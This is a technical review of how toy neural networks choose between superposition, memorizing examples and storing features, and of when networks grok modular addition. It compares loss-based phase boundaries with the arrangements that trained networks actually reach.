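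The same expression, Ē ln(n/Ē), also appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Recovering a signal with k nonzero entries out of n takes on the order of k ln(n/k) random measurements. Elhage and colleagues asked in 2022 whether their phase change was connected to those in compressed sensing.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a ReLU readout correctly identifies which features are active, if each feature is either 0 or 1. When the feature directions overlap little and cover the space evenly, the readout works with high probability for random inputs with up to about m/ln n active features. The width m must therefore be at least on the order of Ē ln n. This suggests that full representation becomes worthwhile at nearly the same width, up to a constant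 factor, at which a one-step readout can be guaranteed to work.

The guarantee is weaker if it has to hold for every possible input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues can then allow only about √m active features, even with the most evenly spread directions, so the width has to grow with the square of the number of active features. Shi and colleagues report a similar, nearly quadratic requirement for linear readouts. The toy model needs less width because its loss is an average and the worst combinations of features are rare.

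*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) took the critical width directly from compressed sensing and used it to predict the loss of narrow toy networks with 10 to 40 features. Predicted and measured losses correlated at 0.93 across 48 configurations. The correlation supports the predicted ranking of the losses but is only indirect evidence for where the boundary lies.

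### From stored examples to stored features

A network that gets fresh inputs at every step has to learn something about features, but one trained on a fixed set can also store the examples themselves. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on sets of T examples, mostly with two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. They again used 10,000 features, but each was active with probability 0.001, so a typical example had about ten active. They scaled every example to length 1 and used the whole training set for each of 50,000 updates.

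With few training examples, the network represented each example as if it were a feature. The hidden vectors of the T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions of the features were scattered irregularly.

Examples are well suited to superposition because only one is the input at a time, and two examples rarely share active features. If each has ten active features out of 10,000, about 99% of pairs share none.

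If no examples share features, a polygon can reproduce all of them exactly. Let each example's hidden vector have length R. The closest neighbours on the polygon are at an angle of 2π/T, so their leakage is proportional to R² cos(2π/T). The biases can cancel exactly this amount and let the correct output through at full strength, provided that

R²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1.

R is about 1.2 for five examples and about 22 for 100. A two-dimensional network can in principle memorize any number of such examples, but more examples require larger weights and more numerical precision.

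With many examples, by contrast, five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. This is generalization only in a modest sense, but the network had just two dimensions. Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of about 69 for this data, though it isn't meant for networks this narrow.

To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues also calculated the dimensionality of each training example, using hidden vectors in place of feature directions. When the hidden vectors form a polygon, each of the T examples has a dimensionality of 2/T. The examples matched this value until T reached about 700. Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear structure. From about 5,000 examples, a few features had high dimensionality.

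The messy range starts at a plausible point. An example shares a feature with about one in a hundred others, so most examples in a set of several hundred have overlaps that the polygon can't handle exactly.

The test loss peaked at about 1.01 in this range. This pattern, in which test loss rises and then falls as the training set or the network grows, is called double descent. Every input has length 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. The networks at the peak did slightly worse than that on new inputs.

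Double descent often occurs when training labels contain errors, but here the targets were exact copies of the inputs. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to the unavoidable error from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers. *Double Descent Demystified* identifies three factors that together cause the peak in ordinary linear regression, and removing any one of them eliminates it.

Henighan and colleagues also varied the training set size T and the number of hidden dimensions m together. The resulting map has regions where more data or a wider network made the test loss worse. In networks with four hidden dimensions, lower weight decay raised the peak in test loss, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it. Longer training also raised the peak. Test loss is therefore a poor order parameter for this transition, and the dimensionality of examples and features is a better one.

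Dimensionality can be useful even when the features are unknown, because it can also be computed for the training examples, which the experimenter always knows. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, applied a variant of it to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A few training images had almost 100 times the typical dimensionality, and these tended to look odd. Olah suggests that the network may have memorized them, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

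### How many examples are enough?

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the results in comments published with the paper. The same three ranges appeared, but the messy one ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples instead of 700 to 5,000, and its test loss reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original team found the cause of these differences, so the location of the transition is less certain than its existence.

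Jermyn also tested two explanations for when networks start to store features. One is that storing examples stops working, for instance because it needs large weights and weight decay limits them. Stronger weight decay should then move the transition to smaller training sets, but it had no visible effect. The other is that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from the features around it. The number of examples needed should then be proportional to 1/p. When Jermyn varied the sparsity, networks started to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. The results fit this prediction less well with more hidden dimensions.

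In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features with p = 0.01 and found the transition at training sets ten times smaller. This fits Jermyn's rule, but it would also fit a threshold proportional to n, because both n and 1/p were ten times smaller. Hobbhahn also found double descent in a network with a ReLU in its hidden layer and in one trained with the usual classification loss, so the effect isn't specific to the original toy model.

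The idea that generalization begins when a model runs out of room to memorize has more support in transformers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 of the 64-token sequences. On real text, double descent began once the training set contained more bits than the model could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples. They measured how much the models stored but not in what form, so these results don't show whether the models switched from storing examples to storing features, as the toy networks did.

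### Comparing the value of an example and a feature

For width, comparing costs gave a formula for the boundary. Jermyn made a similar comparison for training sets in which one example appears R times. If an active feature has a typical size A, learning it reduces the total training loss by about ATp, since it appears in Tp examples. The repeated example has about np active features, so memorizing it reduces the loss by about RAnp. Memorizing is worth more when

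R > T/n.

The sparsity cancels out. In the experiments with n = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the boundary followed R ≈ 0.4T/n when T/n was large. The 0.4 comes from the data because the argument ignores constant factors. When T/n was small, networks needed more repetitions than this formula predicts.

Near this boundary, a network can store examples and features together. When one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, the network stored that example and four features, instead of the usual five features. When more than five examples were repeated, it stored five of them and no features.

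With R = 1, the same comparison predicts that a network trained on an ordinary training set should store features rather than examples once T exceeds about n, whatever the sparsity. In both Henighan and colleagues' and Hobbhahn's settings, np = 10, so T = n is also the point at which each feature has appeared ten times, and this rule agrees with the one based on 1/p. The two rules differ when p changes and n doesn't. If Jermyn's sparsity sweep kept n fixed, its results support the 1/p rule, and the comparison that works for repeated examples gives the wrong boundary for ordinary ones. One likely reason is that the comparison considers only one example and one feature, while a network that forms a polygon stores the whole training set at once.

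## Does training reach the arrangement that the loss favours?

The boundaries derived so far mark where one arrangement of the weights starts to have a lower loss than another. Shi and colleagues point out that these calculations concern an optimum, while maps of trained networks also depend on whether gradient descent reaches one. A run can stop too early or get stuck. Sometimes several arrangements have the same loss, and then something else determines which one appears.

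### Superposition that disappears with longer training

If a network has as many dimensions as features, every feature can have its own dimension and the loss can reach zero at any sparsity, so a correct phase diagram should show no superposition in that case. Bal (2026) included this case when reproducing the superposition phase diagram in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The networks had 20 hidden dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features, with three random starts per cell.

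In the first sweep, with 1,500 steps per run, the networks with 20 features seemed to use superposition anyway. About 8% of the features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% did at 0.99. When Bal trained these cells for 8,000 steps, the share of features with their own dimension returned to 1.00 in all three runs, and the loss fell to about zero.

Bal's explanation is that rare features appear in few training batches, so the network seldom gets a signal about them. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Write u for a feature's squared length ‖Wᵢ‖², and ignore biases and other features. The feature's expected loss is (p/3)(1 − u)², and one step of plain gradient descent increases u by about

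(8/3)ηp·u(1 − u).

The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1/p, so a feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to learn. Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient can weaken this dependence.

Overlaps between features can take even longer to disappear. A positive overlap causes errors whenever one of the two features is active, but a negative overlap causes them only when both are active, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. The average gradient that removes a negative overlap is therefore proportional to p², the probability that both features are active. At p = 0.01, only one input in 10,000 contributes to it.

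Sparsity thus changes both the best arrangement and the speed of training. Since randomly initialized directions overlap, a network that has barely started to learn can look like one that uses superposition. If every network trains for the same number of steps, the error from confusing the two is largest at the sparse end of the phase diagram, which is also where the theory predicts superposition.

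The loss is a poor guide to whether training has reached the arrangement it favours. With 20 features, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 6.7 if every feature is always active, but only 0.067 at p = 0.01. A small loss in a sparse cell can therefore mean that the network has learned nothing. Networks can also keep learning after the loss has levelled off. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks on features of unequal frequency, and the number of neurons that responded to a single feature kept rising well after that point. The networks were still learning rare features, which hardly affected the loss.

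Stopping time also affects what a map of the loss measures. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), training time limits the loss in the early and middle stages, and width limits it only later. If runs stop too soon, differences in loss between widths partly reflect differences in learning speed.

Bal's result for 20 features is convincing because the right answer is known in advance. The rest of the map needs more care, because Bal's printed formula for dimensionality omits a factor of ‖Wᵢ‖² from the definition given earlier. With 80 features that are always active, Bal reports a dedicated share of 1.00, although 20 dimensions can give at most 20 features a dimension each. The omission doesn't affect the control case after long training, where all lengths are close to 1.

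The omitted factor does matter for what Bal calls a third regime, "diffuse sharing". With 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, each feature has a reported dimensionality of about 0.08 and a squared length of about 1.40. Multiplying the two gives about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 that each feature would get if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally. This looks like the full representation that Guo and colleagues found in wide networks.

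### A polygon that training misses

More training steps may not help a network that has settled in an arrangement other than the one the loss favours. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using six features and two hidden dimensions. They took the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature, and derived an exact formula for the loss.

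They then looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. These include minima and saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near any critical point because the gradient is small.

Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points. In a k-gon, k features have directions of equal length at equal angles, and the network ignores the others. The square represents four features exactly and ignores two. Each ignored feature adds 1/18 to the loss, for a total of about 0.111. The pentagon has a loss of about 0.069 and the hexagon about 0.048, so the loss favours the hexagon among these three.

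The polygons also differ in how precisely the weights have to be set, which the local learning coefficient measures. The coefficient is low if there are many ways to change the weights without changing the loss. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the loss. The network has 12 weights and six biases. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't affect the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon and a coefficient of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7.

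This difference matters in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of following a path through them. These probabilities form the posterior. They depend on how well each setting fits the T training examples and on a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. An arrangement can have a high total probability because it fits well or because many nearby settings fit almost as well. Chen and colleagues compare arrangements by their free energy,

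F ≈ T·L + κ ln T + c,

where L is the loss, κ the local learning coefficient and c a constant that they estimate from the prior. The arrangement with the lowest F has the highest probability. With few examples, the pentagon's lower coefficient can outweigh its higher loss. As T grows, the loss term takes over. The two arrangements have equal free energy when

0.02055·T = 1.5 ln T + 2.75,

which gives T ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, the change from pentagon to hexagon occurred between 600 and 700 examples. This is good agreement for a formula that is strictly valid only for large T, although it relies on the estimated constant. Without it, the predicted boundary would be at about 445.

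Gradient descent gave a different result. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, a sample size at which the posterior favours the hexagon. They started the runs close to a square to make transitions easier to observe. The loss stayed on plateaus at the values of known critical points and dropped suddenly between them. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw one go from a pentagon to a hexagon. About three quarters of the 30 runs had no transition.

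The same arrangements mattered in both kinds of learning, and both generally moved from simple arrangements with a high loss to more complex ones with a low loss. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that whenever training moves between two arrangements, the posterior also has a transition between them at some training set size. Their calculations support this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and are inconclusive for those two.

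The posterior can change from one arrangement to another without the trained networks changing too. The two arrangements may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, which gradient descent may be very unlikely to cross. The predicted boundary at 601 examples was about right for the posterior but gave the wrong arrangement for the trained networks.

### Starting from both sides

Chen and colleagues chose their starting points to make transitions visible, so their runs don't show how often ordinary training would find the hexagon. Neubauer and Assis compared two starting points over a wider range of sparsities, in a project they describe as unfinished. They again used six features and two dimensions. For each sparsity, they trained 200 networks from a noisy square and 200 from the hexagon that is optimal for very sparse features, all for 20,000 passes through the data.

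The lowest-loss networks found were hexagons at sparsities of 0.964 and above, a pentagon at 0.938 and various squares at 0.811. At 0.892 there were both pentagons and squares. The loss varied more within each shape than between the two, so a sharp boundary between them at that sparsity would mean little.

Runs that started from a square rarely found the hexagon, even where it was optimal. Many had one or more "dead" features, with small weights and a large negative bias. The ReLU outputs zero for such a feature on every input, so there is almost no gradient to revive it. Neubauer and Assis think dead features are the main reason these runs had a higher average loss.

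Changing from a hexagon to a square was easier. At a sparsity of 0.811, runs that started with a hexagon ended with a square. A map made only from square starts would therefore show squares well into the region where the hexagon has the lower loss. Its boundary would also depend on the learning rate, since a few extra runs suggested that training would reach hexagons more often at a rate of 0.05, ten times larger.

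The optimal hexagon in these experiments has directions of length √2 and biases of −1, unlike the one that Chen and colleagues analyzed. Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, so this hexagon reconstructs the input without error when one feature is active. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0, and the ReLU sets the remaining outputs to 0 because they would otherwise be negative.

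For Chen and colleagues' inputs, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same weights have a loss of 1/12 ≈ 0.083, which is higher than the loss of their hexagon and even their pentagon. Neubauer and Assis quote a technical reason for the omission, that the loss formula isn't smooth at this point, but the different inputs alone would change the optimum. A computed minimum has to use the same distribution of feature values as the training runs.

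### When several arrangements have the same loss

Even when a network reaches the lowest loss, the loss may not determine which arrangement it learns. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to recover 512 features from a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions, using a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Networks trained with different learning rates reached almost the same loss, but those with higher rates had many more neurons that responded to only one feature each. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two.

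Jermyn and colleagues also varied the starting biases. When these were around −1, networks ended up with mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate they tried. They suspect that the different solutions lie in separate basins of the loss, because the networks would otherwise have kept drifting towards one kind of solution after the loss levelled off. The different solutions do not have equal loss on every task. When the networks had to compute absolute values, those with more single-feature neurons had a lower loss.

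Random starting weights can make features share neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a toy model where each input has one active feature and the loss includes a penalty on hidden activity. The penalty tends to concentrate each feature on a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most strongly at the start.

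In a layer of m neurons, two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. They interfere if their weights have the same sign, and one of them has to move, but if the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) shared neurons should remain. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments matched this estimate well.

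These shared neurons hold antipodal pairs, as in the two-feature model, but the features don't have to share. Each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, so a map based on dimensionality would show superposition even though the network has unused dimensions. The loss is the same whether or not the features in a pair share a neuron, because they are never active together.

This result depends heavily on the training data. If features were sometimes active together, putting them on separate neurons would give a lower loss. Bal's networks had independent features and no penalty on activity, and after enough training every feature had its own dimension. A penalty could still keep some pairs of features on the same neuron, because moving a feature to another neuron temporarily spreads it over two, which increases the penalty. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can cause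 features to share a neuron.

### What to check before crediting the loss

The first check is to train for longer, until both the loss and the order parameter stop changing. For plain gradient descent, the step budget should grow at least in proportion to 1/p across the map. Control cells with a known answer, such as Bal's networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, can show whether the budget is large enough. The budget also affects maps of grokking.

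Several random starts are useful, but they may all miss the same arrangement. Starting some runs in each of the arrangements on either side of a boundary is more informative. If all the runs end up in the same arrangement, the starting point probably doesn't matter there. If they don't, comparing their losses shows whether some runs are stuck at a higher loss or the arrangements are tied.

The next step is to compare the trained loss with the computed minimum. If the trained loss is clearly higher, training has not reached the minimum. If it is lower, the calculation has missed a better arrangement, as the three-feature calculation missed the triangle. *Emergent phases of superposition* includes such a comparison, and the number of features represented in the trained networks closely follows the computed optimum.

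The map also depends on which runs it includes. Keeping only the best of many runs brings the map closer to the optimum, but hides how often training reaches it. In Neubauer and Assis's sparsest cells, the best run ends in a hexagon, but most runs that start from a square do not. Reporting the share of runs that reach each arrangement would show both what the loss favours and what training usually produces.

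## How much data does a network need before it stops memorizing?

A network trained on a small part of an addition table usually memorizes it, but the same network learns to add when trained on a larger part. Liu and colleagues explain the boundary by the amount of information in the training set, since a few examples don't determine how the network should arrange the numbers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain it by the size of the weights, since memorizing a small training set takes smaller weights than computing the rule.

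Both explanations imply that a network needs a minimum amount of data to generalize, so finding such a boundary doesn't favour either. They differ in which factors should shift the boundary.

### Equal sums and equal embeddings

Liu and colleagues' toy model learns addition without a modulus. Each number i from 0 to N − 1 has an embedding Eᵢ, a vector that starts random and changes during training. The model adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that has to produce the answer. The answers are arbitrary labels, so they don't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

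Suppose the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. The decoder has to output the label for 14 in both cases. Liu and colleagues consider an ideal model, which fits the training set perfectly and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. In such a model the two inputs must be equal:

E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉.

The network generalizes through equations such as 5 + 9 = 6 + 8. If other training pairs imply this equation, a network trained on 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right without having trained on it.

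Every dimension of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so we can treat each Eᵢ as a single number. Evenly spaced points on a line, Eₖ = a + kb, satisfy all possible equations for any a and b. The training set therefore always leaves at least these two quantities free. It forces the embeddings onto a line if it leaves nothing else free, which means that

rank of the equations = N − 2.

The numbers 0 to 3 show how this works. They form ten unordered pairs, and only the sums 2, 3 and 4 come from more than one pair. This gives three possible equations:

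E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁

E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂

E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

Any two of them imply the third, so the rank can't exceed 2, which is exactly what the line requires.

| Training pairs | Independent equations | Line fixed? | Held-out pairs the model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), (1,1), (0,3), (1,2) | 2 | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| All but (1,2) and (2,2) | 1 | No | 0 of 2 |
| All but (2,2) | 2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |

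The four pairs in the first row, which make up 40% of the table, are enough to space E₀ through E₃ evenly along a line. The first equation puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂, and the second makes the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 0 to 1. But the decoder was trained only on the sums 2 and 3, so it hasn't learned the labels for the six remaining pairs, which all have other sums.

The eight pairs in the second row include every possible answer but give only the first equation, so they don't determine E₃. For example, the embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 5 fit all eight pairs. The decoder then learns to output the label for 3 when its input is 0 + 5 = 5. The held-out pair 1 + 2 produces the input 3, which the decoder never received in training.

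The data fraction is thus only a proxy for the number of independent equations, and with ten numbers it can be far off. The ten pairs that sum to 8 or 9 are enough to fix the line, and they make up 18% of the table. A training set with 85% of the table can fail to fix it if it leaves out the eight pairs that combine 9 with a number from 0 to 7. The number 9 then appears only in 8 + 9 and 9 + 9, and no other pair has either sum.

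Random training sets rarely look like these extremes. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random set fixes the line for ten numbers, which rises steeply around a data fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. They then trained networks and measured an order parameter, the share of all possible equations that the embeddings satisfied. The number of steps needed for this share to reach 95% also changed abruptly around 0.4. Because the order parameter is computed from the embeddings rather than from test accuracy, the match is evidence for the mechanism as well as for the location of the boundary.

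The same theory predicts how long training takes. Liu and colleagues replace the true loss with the average squared error in the equations and train the embeddings on it by gradient descent. The slowest error shrinks at a rate g, so training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηg), where η is the learning rate. Below the threshold, g is usually zero and the embeddings never reach the line. Above it, g grows with the amount of data, so training takes fewer steps. Trained networks followed this trend, although the predicted and measured times agreed only qualitatively.

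### Where the equations stop applying

The rank condition describes what the data allow, but training may achieve less. In one experiment with the numbers 0 to 3, the training set supplied all three equations, but the final embeddings satisfied all, some or none of them, depending on the run. Networks whose embeddings learned ten times faster than the decoder satisfied more equations than networks whose embeddings learned ten times slower. A fast decoder can fit the training pairs before the embeddings become orderly.

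Some networks generalize without satisfying the equations. Embeddings with many dimensions can form a line in one dimension and be random in the others, as long as the decoder doesn't use the random ones.

Modular addition is a bigger problem for the theory. With a modulus, the equations make every step from one number to the next equal, including the step from P − 1 back to 0. The P steps have to add up to zero, so each step must be zero and all the embeddings must coincide. But Liu and colleagues find that the embeddings form a circle. When two pairs of numbers have the same answer, their embedding sums lie on the same line through the centre of the circle, but can be at different distances from the centre. The decoder has to ignore this distance, which the ideal decoder can't do. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring distances between sums as the decoder treats them, but they don't work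 out the threshold for this case.

### What memorizing costs

A network that has fitted its training set can still lower its loss by giving the right answers larger scores, called logits. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues therefore call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

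A memorizing circuit has to store something new for almost every example added to the training set, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. A generalizing circuit already gets the new example right, so the norm it needs stays the same. Memorizing should therefore require a smaller norm than generalizing on very small training sets and a larger one on large training sets. The two norms are equal at the critical dataset size. This size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which multiplies the penalties on both circuits by the same factor.

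This explains which circuit is favoured but not why generalization is late. For generalization to be late, the generalizing circuit also has to develop more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. Test loss fell late when the generalizing table was more efficient and slower to learn, fell immediately when both tables were learned equally fast, and stayed high when the generalizing table was less efficient.

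The simulation also raises the question of what happens when the costs are nearly equal. Suppose a circuit needs norm c to produce logits of size 1, and multiplying its weights by s multiplies its logits by sᵈ. Producing logits of size w then has a squared norm of

c²w^(2/d).

If a generalizing and a memorizing circuit agree on all training examples, only the sum of their strengths affects the training loss, and the penalty on weight norm determines how strength is split between them. Suppose a circuit's strength grows as its norm to the power d. If d is at least 2, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit has all the strength. The memorizing share then jumps at the critical dataset size, as in a first-order transition. If d is below 2, the penalty is lowest for a mixture in which each circuit's strength is proportional to c^(−2d/(2 − d)), where c is the norm the circuit needs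 for unit strength. With d = 1.2, the value in the simulation, a circuit that needs twice the norm gets one eighth as much strength as the other. When d is below 2, the change from memorizing to generalizing is therefore continuous, and networks near the boundary should get some test examples right and others wrong.

### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible examples. To measure the efficiency of each kind of circuit, they needed networks that contained only that kind. They trained the memorizing networks on random labels, which follow no rule. For the generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' norm came from a known algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*,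 had worked out this algorithm from trained weights. The network places each number on several circles and adds by combining rotations.

For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks' norm rose with the number of training examples, while the generalizing networks' norm stayed flat. The theory depends on this pattern. The norm also varied a lot between random starts, so different runs probably have different critical dataset sizes.

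Varma and colleagues then predicted an effect they call ungrokking, which they believed nobody had reported before. A network that has already learned to add should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on the whole table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted, and most of the nine other tasks gave a similar result.

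A lack of constraints does not easily explain ungrokking. A network that can add also fits any subset of the addition table perfectly, so removing examples should not by itself change what the network does. Something else must favor memorizing over adding, and it could be a lower weight norm.

The theory also allows semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes late but only partially. Varma and colleagues looked for it with ten random starts at each of 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalized fully, including one with 1,532 examples that stayed at about 55% for ten million passes. Some of the six might also have generalized fully with more training, so these six runs are weaker evidence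 for a stable mixture than the ungrokking results are for a critical size.

### Two critical sizes

The boundary fell at different dataset sizes in the two experiments. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned to add reached the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

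This resembles the toy models that stayed in a square when a hexagon had a lower loss. On small datasets, Varma and colleagues always found a lower training loss in networks that had first learned the whole table than in networks that started from random weights. So between about 1,000 and 2,000 examples, networks that memorize from a random start seem to be stuck in a worse solution. The ungrokking experiment probably gives a better estimate of the dataset size at which memorizing and generalizing have equal loss, although a network that starts out generalizing could also get stuck.

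How much data a new network needs to generalize therefore depends on how training proceeds, as well as on the relative efficiency of memorizing and generalizing. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the generalizing circuit develops slowly, or why the delay before generalization grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks.

### Too few constraints, or too cheap to memorize?

Varma and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' theory covers a specific kind of addition and a network with limited expressive power, and that it can't explain semi-grokking. They think relative efficiency is what matters in more typical tasks.

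Semi-grokking is not decisive evidence against Liu and colleagues' theory, which allows partial accuracy because a training set can fix the embeddings of some numbers and leave others free. Counting the equations gives a stronger objection. A random set of 1,000 examples modulo 113 contains about 960 different unordered pairs and at most 113 different answers, so it supplies roughly 850 equations for 113 embeddings. The equations don't hold exactly on a circle, but with this many of them, undetermined structure is unlikely to be the reason a new network memorizes 1,000 examples. Networks that had already learned to add also kept much of their accuracy on sets of this size.

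In the toy model with ten numbers, by contrast, many training sets leave an embedding free, and no preference for small weights determines where the network puts it. The two theories may therefore describe different limits. There must be enough data to determine the rule, and enough that following the rule takes smaller weights than memorizing. The boundary is the larger of these two amounts.

One way to separate these explanations is to keep the number of examples fixed and vary which ones are included. A training set that leaves an embedding undetermined should fail even if it is large, and adding a few well-chosen pairs should fix it, while hardly changing how much the network has to memorize. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues came close to this test when they stopped networks from generalizing with a symmetric split, although its roughly 2,400 unordered pairs supply far more equations than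 97 embeddings need. The networks may have failed partly because a symmetric split can be easier to memorize. Varma and colleagues mention a form of memorization that gives a + b and b + a the same answer, which would have only half as much to store on such a split.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks generalize without weight decay, including the one in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues, who argue that networks generalize because weight decay penalizes memorizing, call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They reply that gradient descent probably also favours generalizing circuits for some other reason, and that this effect adds to that of weight decay. This would explain why generalization takes longer when weight decay is weak. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test until someone identifies the other effect. Nanda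 and colleagues, however, found no grokking without regularization in their setup.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue against the role of the weight norm in generalization. They trained one transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113, then used its output probabilities to teach a second one the same operations modulo 107 (distillation). When trained on 20% of the table, the second network didn't generalize from the correct answers alone within 30,000 iterations. With distillation it did, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising.

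This shows that how much data a network needs depends on what it can learn from each example. The result is weaker evidence against the efficiency theory than Singh and colleagues suggest, because their network learned from one that had already generalized and so didn't have to find the rule by itself. When they trained networks on the correct answers instead, with a data fraction of 30% and no weight decay, the networks failed to generalize within 15,000 iterations. A rising norm is also compatible with a growing preference for efficient circuits, because efficiency depends on the logits relative to the norm, and both can rise when nothing limits the weights.

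Twenty percent of the table is also not clearly below the critical size. That is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs. Many of those runs generalized fully after millions of passes, so Singh and colleagues' networks may have needed more time to generalize.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained networks normally on addition modulo 59 and recorded the weight norm at which each one generalized. It stayed between about 55 and 56 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the data, which fits the claim that the norm needed to generalize doesn't depend on the amount of data. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Networks generalized at every value in the main range, but raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they took to do so.

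The network can therefore generalize without a low norm in this setup, although a low norm makes generalization faster. This is consistent with the efficiency theory, since a more efficient circuit produces larger logits and a lower loss even when the norm is fixed. Looking for the critical dataset size with the norm held fixed would test the theory more directly, but Truong and colleagues didn't do this.

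The norm may also be the wrong measure for ranking solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by their local learning coefficient, the measure that Chen and colleagues applied to polygons. In its analysis of small networks with quadratic activations, generalizing solutions have the lower coefficient. If two solutions have almost no loss, the one with the lower coefficient has the higher posterior probability for any large training set. This measure would therefore give a critical dataset size only if the memorizing solution's coefficient grew with the number of examples, as its norm does in Varma and colleagues' account. As in the toy models of superposition, the ranking doesn't determine when training moves from one solution to the other.

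### Memorizing takes time as well as weight

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compare how quickly networks memorize and generalize, without using the norm. They trained transformers on half the table for division modulo a prime. To measure the speed of memorizing separately, they also trained transformers on datasets of the same size with random labels.

Song and Ye found that models large enough to memorize their training set often generalized without any delay. They estimate that their models can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model with 55,000 parameters could just store the training half of the table modulo 113. Larger models memorized faster, and the delay became consistent near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing, though the two sizes differed by a systematic offset. For large primes, the fitted curves implied that no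 model size would consistently show a delay. At 197 and 199, no size that Song and Ye tried showed one in all ten runs.

Speed determines whether a network memorizes before it generalizes, while efficiency concerns which solution it should end up with. A phase diagram coloured by the delay between memorizing and generalizing can therefore have a boundary where the final circuit doesn't change.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tested the premise of Varma and colleagues that each extra example makes memorizing harder. Transformers had to produce the score matrix that a standard algorithm computes for two short DNA sequences. Each answer also included four random bits, which the network could only memorize. The network learned these bits more slowly when the dataset was larger, which supports the premise if difficulty is measured by time.

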